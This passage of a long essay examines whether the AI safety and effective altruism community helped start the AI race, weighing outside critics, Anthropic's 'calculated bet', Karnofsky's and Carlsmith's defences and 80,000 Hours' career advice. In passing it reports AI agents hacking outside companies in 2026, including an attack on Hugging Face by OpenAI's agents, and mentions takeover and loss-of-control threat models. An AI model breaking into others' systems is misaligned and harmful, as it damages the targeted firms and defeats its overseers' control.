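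Supporters could lend this respectability without knowing why a company wanted it. In the discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, one reader thought Anthropic built advanced models largely to get "a seat at the table" with its rivals. Another asked why nobody considered the simpler possibility that Anthropic wanted to build a godlike AI before its rivals did. Nobody has measured how many recruits, investors or officials the community's approval won over, so the effect of this credibility may have been large or negligible.

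Warnings about AI also spread the idea that it would soon be immensely powerful. Torres traces this to a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. Its topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when an AI begins to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent. Legg posted to the list years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Torres thinks it plausible that there would be no AI race without the people who gave these warnings.

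That probably goes too far. Altman was partly teasing a man who kept attacking his company, as Torres acknowledges. Most of the technology also came from elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that universities produced the first artificial neural networks and the basic methods for training them, and that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT. Yudkowsky's circle supplied ambition more than technique, but ambition was scarce when most scientists thought AGI was disreputable. Torres and some of the dissenters agree on this. A contributor to *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argued that believers still drove the push towards AGI more than money or geopolitics did, and that the vision might fade if the three companies closed. That is much harder to believe now that Meta has a superintelligence laboratory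 and technology giants have invested billions.

It's also hard to see how anyone could have warned people about a machine that could outthink humanity without making some of them want it. The community could hardly have avoided that harm, but it could have avoided introducing those people to investors.

### The outside critics

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wired published an attack on effective altruism by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement, which she described as overwhelmingly white and male, was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". She was concerned with systems that already existed,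 and contrasted a company that used artists' work without their consent with Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built language technology to revive te reo Māori and licensed its data so that Māori would benefit first. She urged readers to stop choosing between an apocalypse "imagined by the privileged few" and a utopia promised by Silicon Valley.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), seven overlapping movements share the hope that AGI will transform humanity and carry its descendants into space. The acronym stands for those movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the hope to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that eugenicist attitudes to race, class and disability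 survive in the effort to build AGI, and that its builders talk about safety and benefiting humanity to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety rules for a tool once they know what it is for.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that greed is usually enough to explain what a company does. Greed explains why Microsoft and Amazon invest in AI, on this view, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument is persuasive for DeepMind at least, since hardly anyone was willing to fund work on AGI in 2010.

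The link to eugenics is weaker support for the argument. An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and a person who has never heard of transhumanism can still worry about losing control of a powerful machine. The acronym also groups people who want very different things. Torres accepts that many employees of these companies reject such visions or don't know about them.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began in 2022 by looking at who received money from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. They wanted to know what a sudden fortune would do for a small, close-knit group. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), their ethnography, treats the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It covers four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice,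 forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job building language models, and spend the evenings reading safety research on a forum. People who have followed such a path now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and have brought the community's ideas with them. By contrast, Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors had accepted FTX grants to free themselves from teaching, without asking about the ideas behind the funding.

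Ethnography can show how beliefs spread but not whether they are right, because true beliefs also spread through friends, forums and grants. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and she doesn't accuse them of fraud. She worries that so much of their research circulates without peer review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers some support. Its pilot study of ten alignment papers found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny, and without a comparison group the study can't show that alignment researchers check one another less than other computer scientists do.

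### Advertising, distraction and power

Outside critics often say that talk of extinction advertises the product, because a chatbot whose successors might overthrow humanity seems impressive. On Overthink, Ahmed attributed this criticism to Gebru and extended it to people who want to stop AI altogether. In her view, calling AI systems too powerful to build encourages everyone to assume that they work as claimed.

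Fear of AI has attracted money, including Musk's and Tallinn's. But this doesn't explain why MIRI, which sells no chatbots, gives the direst warnings and wants the companies to stop. A warning can be good publicity and still be true. Ahmed wondered in 2024 what people who expected AGI within three to five years would say once that time had passed. It hasn't yet, and the systems may still fall short of what their makers promise. But AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss claims about their power as a sales pitch.

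Critics also argue that speculation about the future draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as those the police arrest because a face recognition system misidentified them. Politicians can deal with only so many problems in a year. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, object that such reasoning lets whoever defines catastrophe decide whose suffering counts. They note that frontier companies' safety policies mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that few require any action when a model discriminates.

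They also tried to measure the shift by having a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by subject, using their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers.

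Safety research did grow, from roughly 35 papers a year to about 1,300, but this does not show that it pushed ethics research aside. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so ethics research could have nearly tripled while keeping the same share. The contrast between the fields is also partly a result of how they were defined. The model had to give each paper a single label, and "ethics" covered discrimination and other harms to people and groups. A paper about a racist chatbot would usually count as ethics, even if the chatbot was very dangerous.

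AI safety and AI ethics do seem to be separate fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers mostly stayed within their own field. That probably wastes effort, since researchers in both worry about opaque systems and want humans to oversee them. But the critics have not shown that the victims of present harms would otherwise have received the attention that went to extinction. Without the talk of extinction, many politicians might have ignored AI.

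The critics' strongest charge is that a few thousand people with similar educations, and a handful of very rich donors, made a decision that affects everyone. The technology researcher Jacob Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress. Ahmed said that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She compared this unfavourably with the disclosures people expect when a tobacco company pays for research.

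Effective altruists believed that AI might kill everyone, and some of them helped to build it without asking the people whose lives they thought they were risking. Many of the dissenters make this complaint too, and the community's good intentions don't answer it. Open Philanthropy, to its credit, published its conflicts of interest when it funded OpenAI. The community's defenders can also rightly say that AI would hardly have become democratic without them, because Google's executives and Meta's shareholders are a small and wealthy group as well, but this shows only that others might have done the same thing.

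### Where the critics contradict each other

Dissenters and outside critics both say that the community helped start an AI race, and neither group accepts "someone else will build it" as an excuse. Some people use arguments from both groups. Ellen cites Gebru's paper on language models as an example of how a careful safety researcher writes, and his attack on Anthropic's choice of causes is one she could have made. Torres uses the prophets' own predictions to accuse them of hypocrisy.

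The two cases still disagree about whether the community's warnings did harm, so they can't simply be added together. Dissenters think that AGI may be close and lethal, so the community was right to warn about it but wrong to help build it. Many outside critics think the warnings themselves did much of the damage, because they made AGI seem inevitable and important. Dissenters see Yudkowsky as the man who saw the danger and says the companies should stop, while Torres counts him among those most responsible for the race and says he wants AGI himself as soon as it is safe.

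The outside critics and the dissenters also disagree about how much harm the community did. If AGI is a fantasy, nobody has brought it closer, and the community is guilty of wasting money and helping to sell flawed products. If AGI could kill everyone, bringing it closer may be among the worst things anyone has done, but then the attention to that danger, which outside critics resent, was justified. A critic can consistently believe that AI is powerful enough to do serious damage and will never become a superintelligence, but must then give up the dissenters' worst accusation, that the community increased the risk of extinction.

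Their remedies conflict as well. MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced research and would send talented people to help governments prepare. Gebru and Torres want companies to give up general-purpose systems and build tools for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease. A government could do both, but Ahmed warns politicians that speculative risks take time away from problems with solutions they could test now, while MIRI thinks a government that delays the halt may not get another chance.

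## The case that taking part was right

Most people who defend the community's part in building AI agree with the dissenters about the danger. They think that AI might kill everyone and that companies are developing it too fast, but also that some of the people who believe this should help build it. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic tries to give its models, contains a short version of this reasoning. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

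The argument has four steps. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not people worried about its risks help. Some safety work can only be done at a company with the most advanced models. A company run by worried people will do more of this work than its rivals would. And the good that company does will outweigh the harm of adding another fast competitor. Defenders have explained at length why powerful AI is coming and why safety research needs advanced models, but they have said much less about how to weigh the good against the harm.

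### Research on the most advanced models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains why the company builds systems that it thinks could be disastrous. It gives four reasons why safety research on small models is not enough. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods fail on weak models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model must be able to criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

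These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to advanced models, but weaker reasons for founding a company to build them, because an existing developer could give outsiders access. Anthropic's founders could hardly have counted on that in 2021. But in September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. If companies keep such promises, outsiders will be able to do more of the work that once seemed to require a frontier company. Still, a company that grants access can withdraw it, and Altman was taking up a suggestion from Amodei, who runs a frontier company himself.

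Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its plan involved a difficult trade-off. Safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The company said it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, then began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The restraint was temporary but real, since an earlier release might have made Anthropic famous before ChatGPT existed.

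How much good such a company can do depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. If the problem is easy, catastrophe is unlikely whoever builds AI, and a careful company adds little. If it is hard but solvable, the company's research could decide the outcome. If it is practically unsolvable, Anthropic said, its role would be to show that safety methods cannot prevent catastrophe and to "sound the alarm". But a company that keeps building until it finds proof of danger may find it too late, because, as Anthropic also warned, an unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist.

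In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Andy Matuschak found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" about risk because it ignored incentives. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also asked why other companies would take any notice of the safety research Anthropic published. Anthropic now says that commercial success is central to its mission, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This may well be true, but it lets Anthropic describe almost any profitable decision as good for safety.

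### What rivals would do without Anthropic

Karnofsky defended his employer in a long interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He scored humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, and gave things a roughly 50% chance of going well if people remained this reckless. But he rejected the usual view that every AI company would like to slow down and keeps racing only because the others do.

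That picture is a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Karnofsky accepts that people in such a situation should cooperate. For example, people shouldn't litter, because the world would be better if everyone who reasoned the same way also refrained. He thinks AI is different because too many of the players don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the danger, and some may not care. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, those players would think "This is awesome!" and find it easier to recruit people who wanted to win.

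He gave three ways a competitive company can reduce risk. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can become known as the responsible employer, so that rivals have to behave better to attract staff. It can also report publicly how powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use. How far Anthropic has changed the industry in these ways is an empirical question, but none of them requires it to be the only careful company.

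Karnofsky compared the search for cheap safety measures with campaigns for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Advocates asked grocers and fast food chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many agreed after small protests because the change cost them little. He thought the companies had kept perhaps half of these pledges or more. He argued that AI companies might agree just as easily if somebody worked out what to ask for. The comparison supports pressuring companies better than it supports founding one, since the advocates won those pledges without producing eggs themselves. Karnofsky would reply that only people with advanced models can find out which measures are cheap and effective, but it is then still a question whether they could get access to those models without founding a company.

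He told Wiblin that his marriage to Anthropic's president gave him an unusual reason to join the company. A nonprofit's great advantage over a company is its independence, but nobody would have regarded him as independent wherever he worked. He did not think everyone concerned about AI should follow him, and he praised organisations outside the companies.

The case for taking part depends on what rivals would do. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* illustrates this with an invented example in which two countries are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country wins, 60 percent if the second wins, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the first country is sure that its rival will rush, rushing too lowers the danger by 10 points. If it expects the rival to wait, rushing raises the danger by 40 points. The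 example is therefore a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing would be the better choice either way. A country that assumes its rival will rush may cause it to do so.

On the same figures, winning the race reduces the danger far less than an agreement would. Suppose the first country could give up its chance of winning to seek a deal. If the attempt failed, the rival would win and the danger would be 60 percent, but the attempt would still be safer if it had better than a one in five chance of success. Real probabilities could be very different. Carlsmith also accepts that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever anyone else does, and may not want an agreement. Karnofsky thinks several companies are like this.

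Events in 2026 partly tested his view. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to support an international system that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories said that no company could risk stopping alone, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. In a statement quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. On 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support within hours. At the end of November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

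These people seem to prefer slowing down together, which Karnofsky said was not the case. He might answer that statements are easy to make, and that one determined rival is enough to keep a race going. The Business Times noted that the American companies face stiff competition from Chinese ones, and Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting technical progress. The call also had commercial motives. An analyst told TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that investors would be paying for Anthropic's reputation for safety when it sold shares to the public. Even so, the claim that Anthropic's main rivals would simply celebrate if it slowed down is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

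The same events also give participation some support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) had argued in February that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. Activists had been asking for a slowdown for years, and the heads of rival companies did not all back them in a single day. But Altman was already discussing the need to slow down with White House officials in July, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had frightened many people, so nobody can say how much Anthropic's position at the frontier added.

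Others object that people concluded too quickly that someone would build AI regardless. In the AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace grants that slowing AI down would be very difficult, but points out that people who want to solve alignment are enthusiastic about tackling enormous difficulties. It is far from obvious that restraining AI is harder than building a safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds a dangerous one. This is a fair criticism of a community that put its money and talent into AI companies when it had hardly tried to slow them down.

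### A bet without a stopping point

Anthropic used the argument for participation again in February 2026, when it rewrote its RSP. Many readers had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop, alone if necessary, when it could not make a dangerous model safe. The new policy contains no such promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the company's main reason as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic writes in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

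Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change since early 2025, added that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also said the old policy had given staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous, since that conclusion could have had dire consequences for the company. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment more than a dozen times. Another thought people had chosen careers because of that promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected these policies to work by leading to regulation, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

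Whoever is right about the promise, the change exposes a serious weakness in the argument for participation. If a careful company should join a dangerous race because worse competitors are in it, then apparently it should stay in as long as they do, however dangerous the race becomes. Karnofsky, however, thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, and he has written a private document about them. But he doubts he could describe them precisely enough for a commitment, because so much depends on politics and on what evidence would persuade people. His doubts are reasonable, but without such a description outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has stayed in too long.

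### Who would take their places

Karnofsky made a related argument about the people inside these companies. He asked Wiblin to imagine that everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly, because some talented people would no longer work on it. He would welcome the slowdown by itself, but he thought the overall result would be bad, since the people who remained would get most of the money and talent and would care less about the danger.

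Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom fear that AI could cause extinction. If all 200 resigned and the company filled 180 of their posts with people who don't share that fear, it would have only 2 percent fewer researchers, but none who were worried about extinction. That could be a bad exchange even for someone who badly wants AI to slow down. It would be a better one if the 200 included people the company could not replace.

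The argument shows why it would be bad for every worried person to leave, but not that any particular person should join. In the imaginary company, going from 200 worried researchers to 201 may change nothing. Joining also helps only if worried researchers act differently from their colleagues when it matters, and still do so after years of working beside them.

Leaving an AI company can also have an effect. TheWrap reported that Jacob Coxon, an AI scientist, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 and warned that people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade. According to The Business Times, his resignation, three days before Amodei's call for a slowdown, helped bring fear of AI into the mainstream. Defenders of participation can point out that Coxon could not have resigned without first joining. Their opponents can answer that this is a reason to join for a while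 and then resign publicly, which few people who take these jobs seem to plan.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The most candid defence of working at an AI company came from Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to join Anthropic in November 2025. He was going to help design Claude's character, which he thought might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI. He wasn't sure, partly because he might do more good elsewhere, a question he declined to discuss.

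Carlsmith first considered the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. He largely sympathised, but thought that an obedient system could also do terrible harm if its instructions were badly chosen, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. There are also many possibilities between obedience and open defiance, and the instructions matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He went on to do this work himself, and Anthropic credits him with writing significant parts of Claude's constitution.

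On the larger question of whether Anthropic should exist, Carlsmith thought that it was "net positive in expectation", meaning that its likely benefits outweighed its likely harms once he allowed for the chance of each. He listed useful actions that a frontier company is well placed to take:

- setting a good example for the industry and pressing others to follow it
- doing alignment research on frontier models and sharing the results
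- studying frightening behaviour in models and showing it to others
- switching to a huge programme of automated alignment research when the time is right
- arguing for the right regulations and pauses
- understanding the technical situation in detail and explaining it to officials and the public
- "freaking out at the right time and in the right way", if that becomes appropriate

He weighed these against Anthropic's contribution to the race, to shorter timelines and to risky development. He accepted that its researchers had accelerated capabilities in the past, and gave Dario Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. He felt worse about the present world when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he warned that anyone imagining this should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was "less sure than I'd like to be" of the answer.

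Carlsmith did not estimate how much Anthropic had shortened timelines or how much its good actions had reduced the danger, so readers have only his judgement that one outweighs the other. He was also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, which is a problem for his list. Anthropic can afford to publish research, and doing so may even help sell the product. Arguing for a pause, or turning the whole company over to alignment research, would do the most good in an emergency but could be very expensive, so he trusted the company least to do these things.

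He did not think his choice depended on whether Anthropic was harmful overall. Joining a harmful organisation usually adds to the harm, but some jobs there reduce it. He knew people doing good safety work at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believed they were right to be there. Whether such work is morally permissible is a separate question, which he answered mostly by intuition.

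Carlsmith answered several objections to safety-minded people taking these jobs. One is that they should instead work from outside the companies on capability restraint, which means slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI. He strongly supported restraint, but he argued that a pause gives time for safety research that somebody still has to do, and he did not want to depend on a pause lasting indefinitely. He also thought that people inside a company could help bring about restraint by providing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

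Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who work on AI safety. When so many of them share an employer, they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and one company's mistakes could damage much of the field. He admitted that he was adding to the problem, and offered little in reply except that his particular job was better done at Anthropic and that it helped to have colleagues who shared his concerns.

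A new job could also change what Carlsmith said and believed. He had agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for what he published about his work there. He could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself, and he has continued to do so. He expected subtler pressure from colleagues, from being busy and from owning shares, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. In his later essay on restraint, he argues that it should be illegal to develop dangerously powerful AI until a neutral third party has certified its safety, with standards at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

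The last objection was that people might take his move as an endorsement. Carlsmith replied that to some extent it was, since he felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. He tried to limit the signal by saying exactly what he thought. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future in double digits, and believed that Anthropic might play a part in this. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the best available plan was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem in a hurry. He held that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to do what it was doing.

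He thought the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence could not justify the risk at present, and that the only acceptable reason for trying to build it was that someone else would do so anyway. He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. But he thought a time might come when it should leave the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay was a full justification for not working at Anthropic, that he had somehow concluded the opposite, and that he should have worked for an international treaty instead. Most of those who voted on the comment disagreed with it, and the accusation that he was rationalising goes beyond the evidence. Someone can consistently think that an industry should not exist and that, while it does, some good people should work in it. But his argument depends entirely on the claim that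 someone else will build superintelligence. If worried people could stop the race by refusing to take part and campaigning together, then by his own reasoning he should leave.

### The defence of speed

Other people defend the community's record by denying that faster AI is a harm. When Habryka and Pace published their regrets about the founding of the AI companies, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a short April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He agreed that the movements had been remarkably influential, but gave that influence "a different valence" and offered his congratulations. This defence depends on the community's contribution having been large, while Karnofsky's works best if it was small, so anyone who uses both has to decide which it was.

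Cowen's post also argues that safety and progress come together: "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Experience partly supports him. Company leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, when agents had become capable enough to break into other firms' systems. But Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people at the Puerto Rico conference were interested in safety long before AI could do much, so interest does not always depend on progress. And even if interest in safety grows, safety research may not keep up with AI.

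Cowen also called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists, and predicted that their warnings would give national security officials more power over AI. He doubted that the Doomsters would like the result. He was mocking them as much as defending them, since he implied that they had achieved something good by accident.

He did not spell out why faster AI is good, but the usual reason is that it could cure diseases and make people richer. A rough calculation shows how safe it would have to be. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI arriving a year early would prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people now alive, the earlier arrival would be expected to save more lives than it ends if it raises the chance of extinction by less than about three quarters of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the limit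 falls below a tenth of a point. Carlsmith thinks that even a purely selfish person would probably do better to delay superintelligence for at least a few years. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept far less risk than these figures allow, so the defence of speed is persuasive mainly to people who think extinction is very unlikely.

Others value speed because they want their own country to win. When reporters asked President Trump about the threat in September 2026, he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. In a more cautious version of this argument, Carlsmith worries that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage or concentrate power over AI in too few hands, and he thinks some forms of restraint could therefore do more harm than good. But a country gains from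 being first only if it can control what it has built, and he doubts that anyone yet knows how.

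## Judging each job separately: the advice of 80,000 Hours

Most people considering a job at an AI company have no say in whether the company exists and only want to know whether to take the job. The dissenters would tell nearly all of them to refuse, while Karnofsky's argument shows only that it would be bad if everyone refused. 80,000 Hours, which sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated", takes a position in between. It thinks a few kinds of job at frontier companies are among the best ways to reduce the danger, and that most of the rest probably add to it. It therefore advises people to judge the role, the company and their own character.

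### What eleven experts advised

Before writing its first review of these jobs, 80,000 Hours asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a role that makes AI more powerful. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* contains all their answers. On a rough count, three were strongly opposed, one advised scepticism by default, and seven thought such work could be worthwhile, some only under strict conditions.

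One opponent compared AI companies to people who pull an asteroid towards the Earth in the hope of making a profit. Another argued that speeding up AGI leaves less time for safety research. Suppose humanity would survive for five years after inventing AGI, and a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or ten years with one. Researchers who wait for AGI before starting would run out of time, and speeding up its arrival would make the shortage worse.

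By contrast, one respondent thought effective altruists worry too much about speeding up AI. They argued that a single engineer usually has a small effect, and could easily outweigh it by learning useful skills or helping a company do better safety research. Another thought it acceptable for someone to take a capabilities job at a large company if they could help rival companies trust one another. This respondent suggested that lowering one company's estimate of the chance of betrayal by a rival by about one percentage point would be enough.

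The respondents in the middle cared more about the kind of work. One objected mainly to research that makes large models cheaper to train, and told students not to worry because most student projects never matter much. Another would avoid raising money for a company or creating excitement about its results. Two warned that a workplace can change people's beliefs. A person might join a company to learn, make friends there, and come to think the danger is overblown without hearing a good argument for that view.

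The count shows why 80,000 Hours could not simply defer to the experts. But readers can't infer from it what share of experts hold each view, because the site chose people it knew to disagree and half of them did not reply.

### How the advice became more cautious

80,000 Hours' June 2023 review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, was fairly encouraging. It said that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many roles that involved it, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. For people early in their careers, it said, the job's biggest effect would probably be on their "career capital", the site's term for skills, connections and reputation. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". It warned readers off some jobs, including marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models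 more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

In August 2024 the site substantially revised the review. It replaced the reassuring description of the three companies with an account of OpenAI's recent troubles. The board had dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty and lost the struggle that followed. Several senior safety staff had resigned, reportedly because their team never got the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. The list of jobs to avoid also grew, and now covers research and engineering to make models more powerful, as well as business, product, design, communications, personnel, sales and operations.

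80,000 Hours still favours four kinds of work at these companies:

- technical safety research and engineering
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI
- designing and carrying out company policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as protecting a model from theft

80,000 Hours argues that people in these roles work directly on the largest dangers, so they can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. They also have better models, more computing power and more knowledgeable colleagues than they would outside. The case is probably clearest for security. A stolen model is dangerous whether or not its owner was careless, so a person who prevents the theft does good without having to trust the company's leaders. The case for governance work is more doubtful, and 80,000 Hours concedes in a footnote that this work amounts to companies helping to shape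 the rules for themselves and their competitors.

For everything else, the site's rule of thumb is to avoid any job that has speeding up progress towards transformative AI as one of its main effects. It calls this rule "pretty reasonable", though not always decisive. Someone may still take a job on its list of roles to avoid if they have great confidence in the company's leaders and structures. This exception is too generous, because people who apply to an AI company tend to think well of it, and the review itself warns that employees are selected for believing in their company's decisions. Applicants who trust a company enough to use the exception are therefore less likely to have examined it critically.

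80,000 Hours also asks readers to consider whether they understand the risks well, resist social pressure and could afford to leave, since it thinks people like this are best suited to these jobs. It suggests that people who take the jobs keep friends outside the company and notice if their duties change. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead. The advice is sensible, but few people can tell in advance how well they will resist the influence of a well-paid job and likeable colleagues.

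Both versions link to an article by Karnofsky and disclose that he co-founded the site's largest funder. The revised version also discloses his marriage to Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Although these ties don't make the advice wrong, they mean that a site which tells people whether to work at Anthropic gets much of its money from a funder with family connections to the company.

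In September 2026 the page still carried the August 2024 text, with minor updates. It listed the leading companies as of summer 2024 and said that powerful AI might arrive "in the next few decades". It also said that work done after pretraining, a model's initial training, is less likely to speed up progress. That advice is out of date, because since late 2024 companies have used reinforcement learning after pretraining to make models much better at reasoning. A reader who followed it could join one of the teams that most affect the pace of AI while believing the job was fairly harmless.

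### One six-thousandth of the field

One of the eleven experts tried to estimate the harm a single person does. About 6,000 people were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more author would add 1/6,000 to the total. The expert thought this trivial compared with what a worried person might achieve by working on capabilities for a while, such as bringing ideas from another field into safety research or influencing how a company behaves.

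The fraction looks less trivial when converted into time. Suppose that the pace of AI is proportional to the number of people working on it. One extra researcher working for a year then brings powerful AI closer by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Every safety researcher has that much less time to work before it arrives. If there are 3,000 of them by then, they lose half a researcher-year in total. Two years in a capabilities job would therefore take one researcher-year from the safety field, which the person could make up for with a year of safety research. On these figures, the expert's argument works only for people who later move to safety.

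The answer depends heavily on the choice of 6,000. Many conference authors have no effect on the largest models. If only 1,000 people set the pace, the safety field loses three researcher-years for every year an extra person works. But the movement's own introduction puts the number of people making AI more powerful in the hundreds of thousands, and with 300,000 the loss falls to a hundredth of a researcher-year. A headcount may also exaggerate what one person adds, because progress also depends on chips and money, which a new engineer doesn't bring.

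People can also differ greatly from the average. Another expert described AI as a small field where talent is extremely concentrated and the best researchers each account for a large part of the progress. The 1/6,000 argument is about someone who is average at capabilities research and might be exceptional at safety. But a person talented enough to lead a new area of safety research would probably also be well above average at building AI.

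Small effects also add up when many people follow the same advice. A hundred extra researchers would be 1/60 of the expert's total. On the same assumptions, they would bring AI closer by six days for every year they work. A careers adviser therefore has to count everyone who follows its recommendation, even though an individual can reasonably consider only their own career.

The expert admitted that the argument does not apply to large companies or funders. That exception covers the community's biggest financial contributions, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and FTX's investment in Anthropic. The people who led the work on GPT-3 were not average researchers either. At most, then, the argument excuses the ordinary engineers who followed them.

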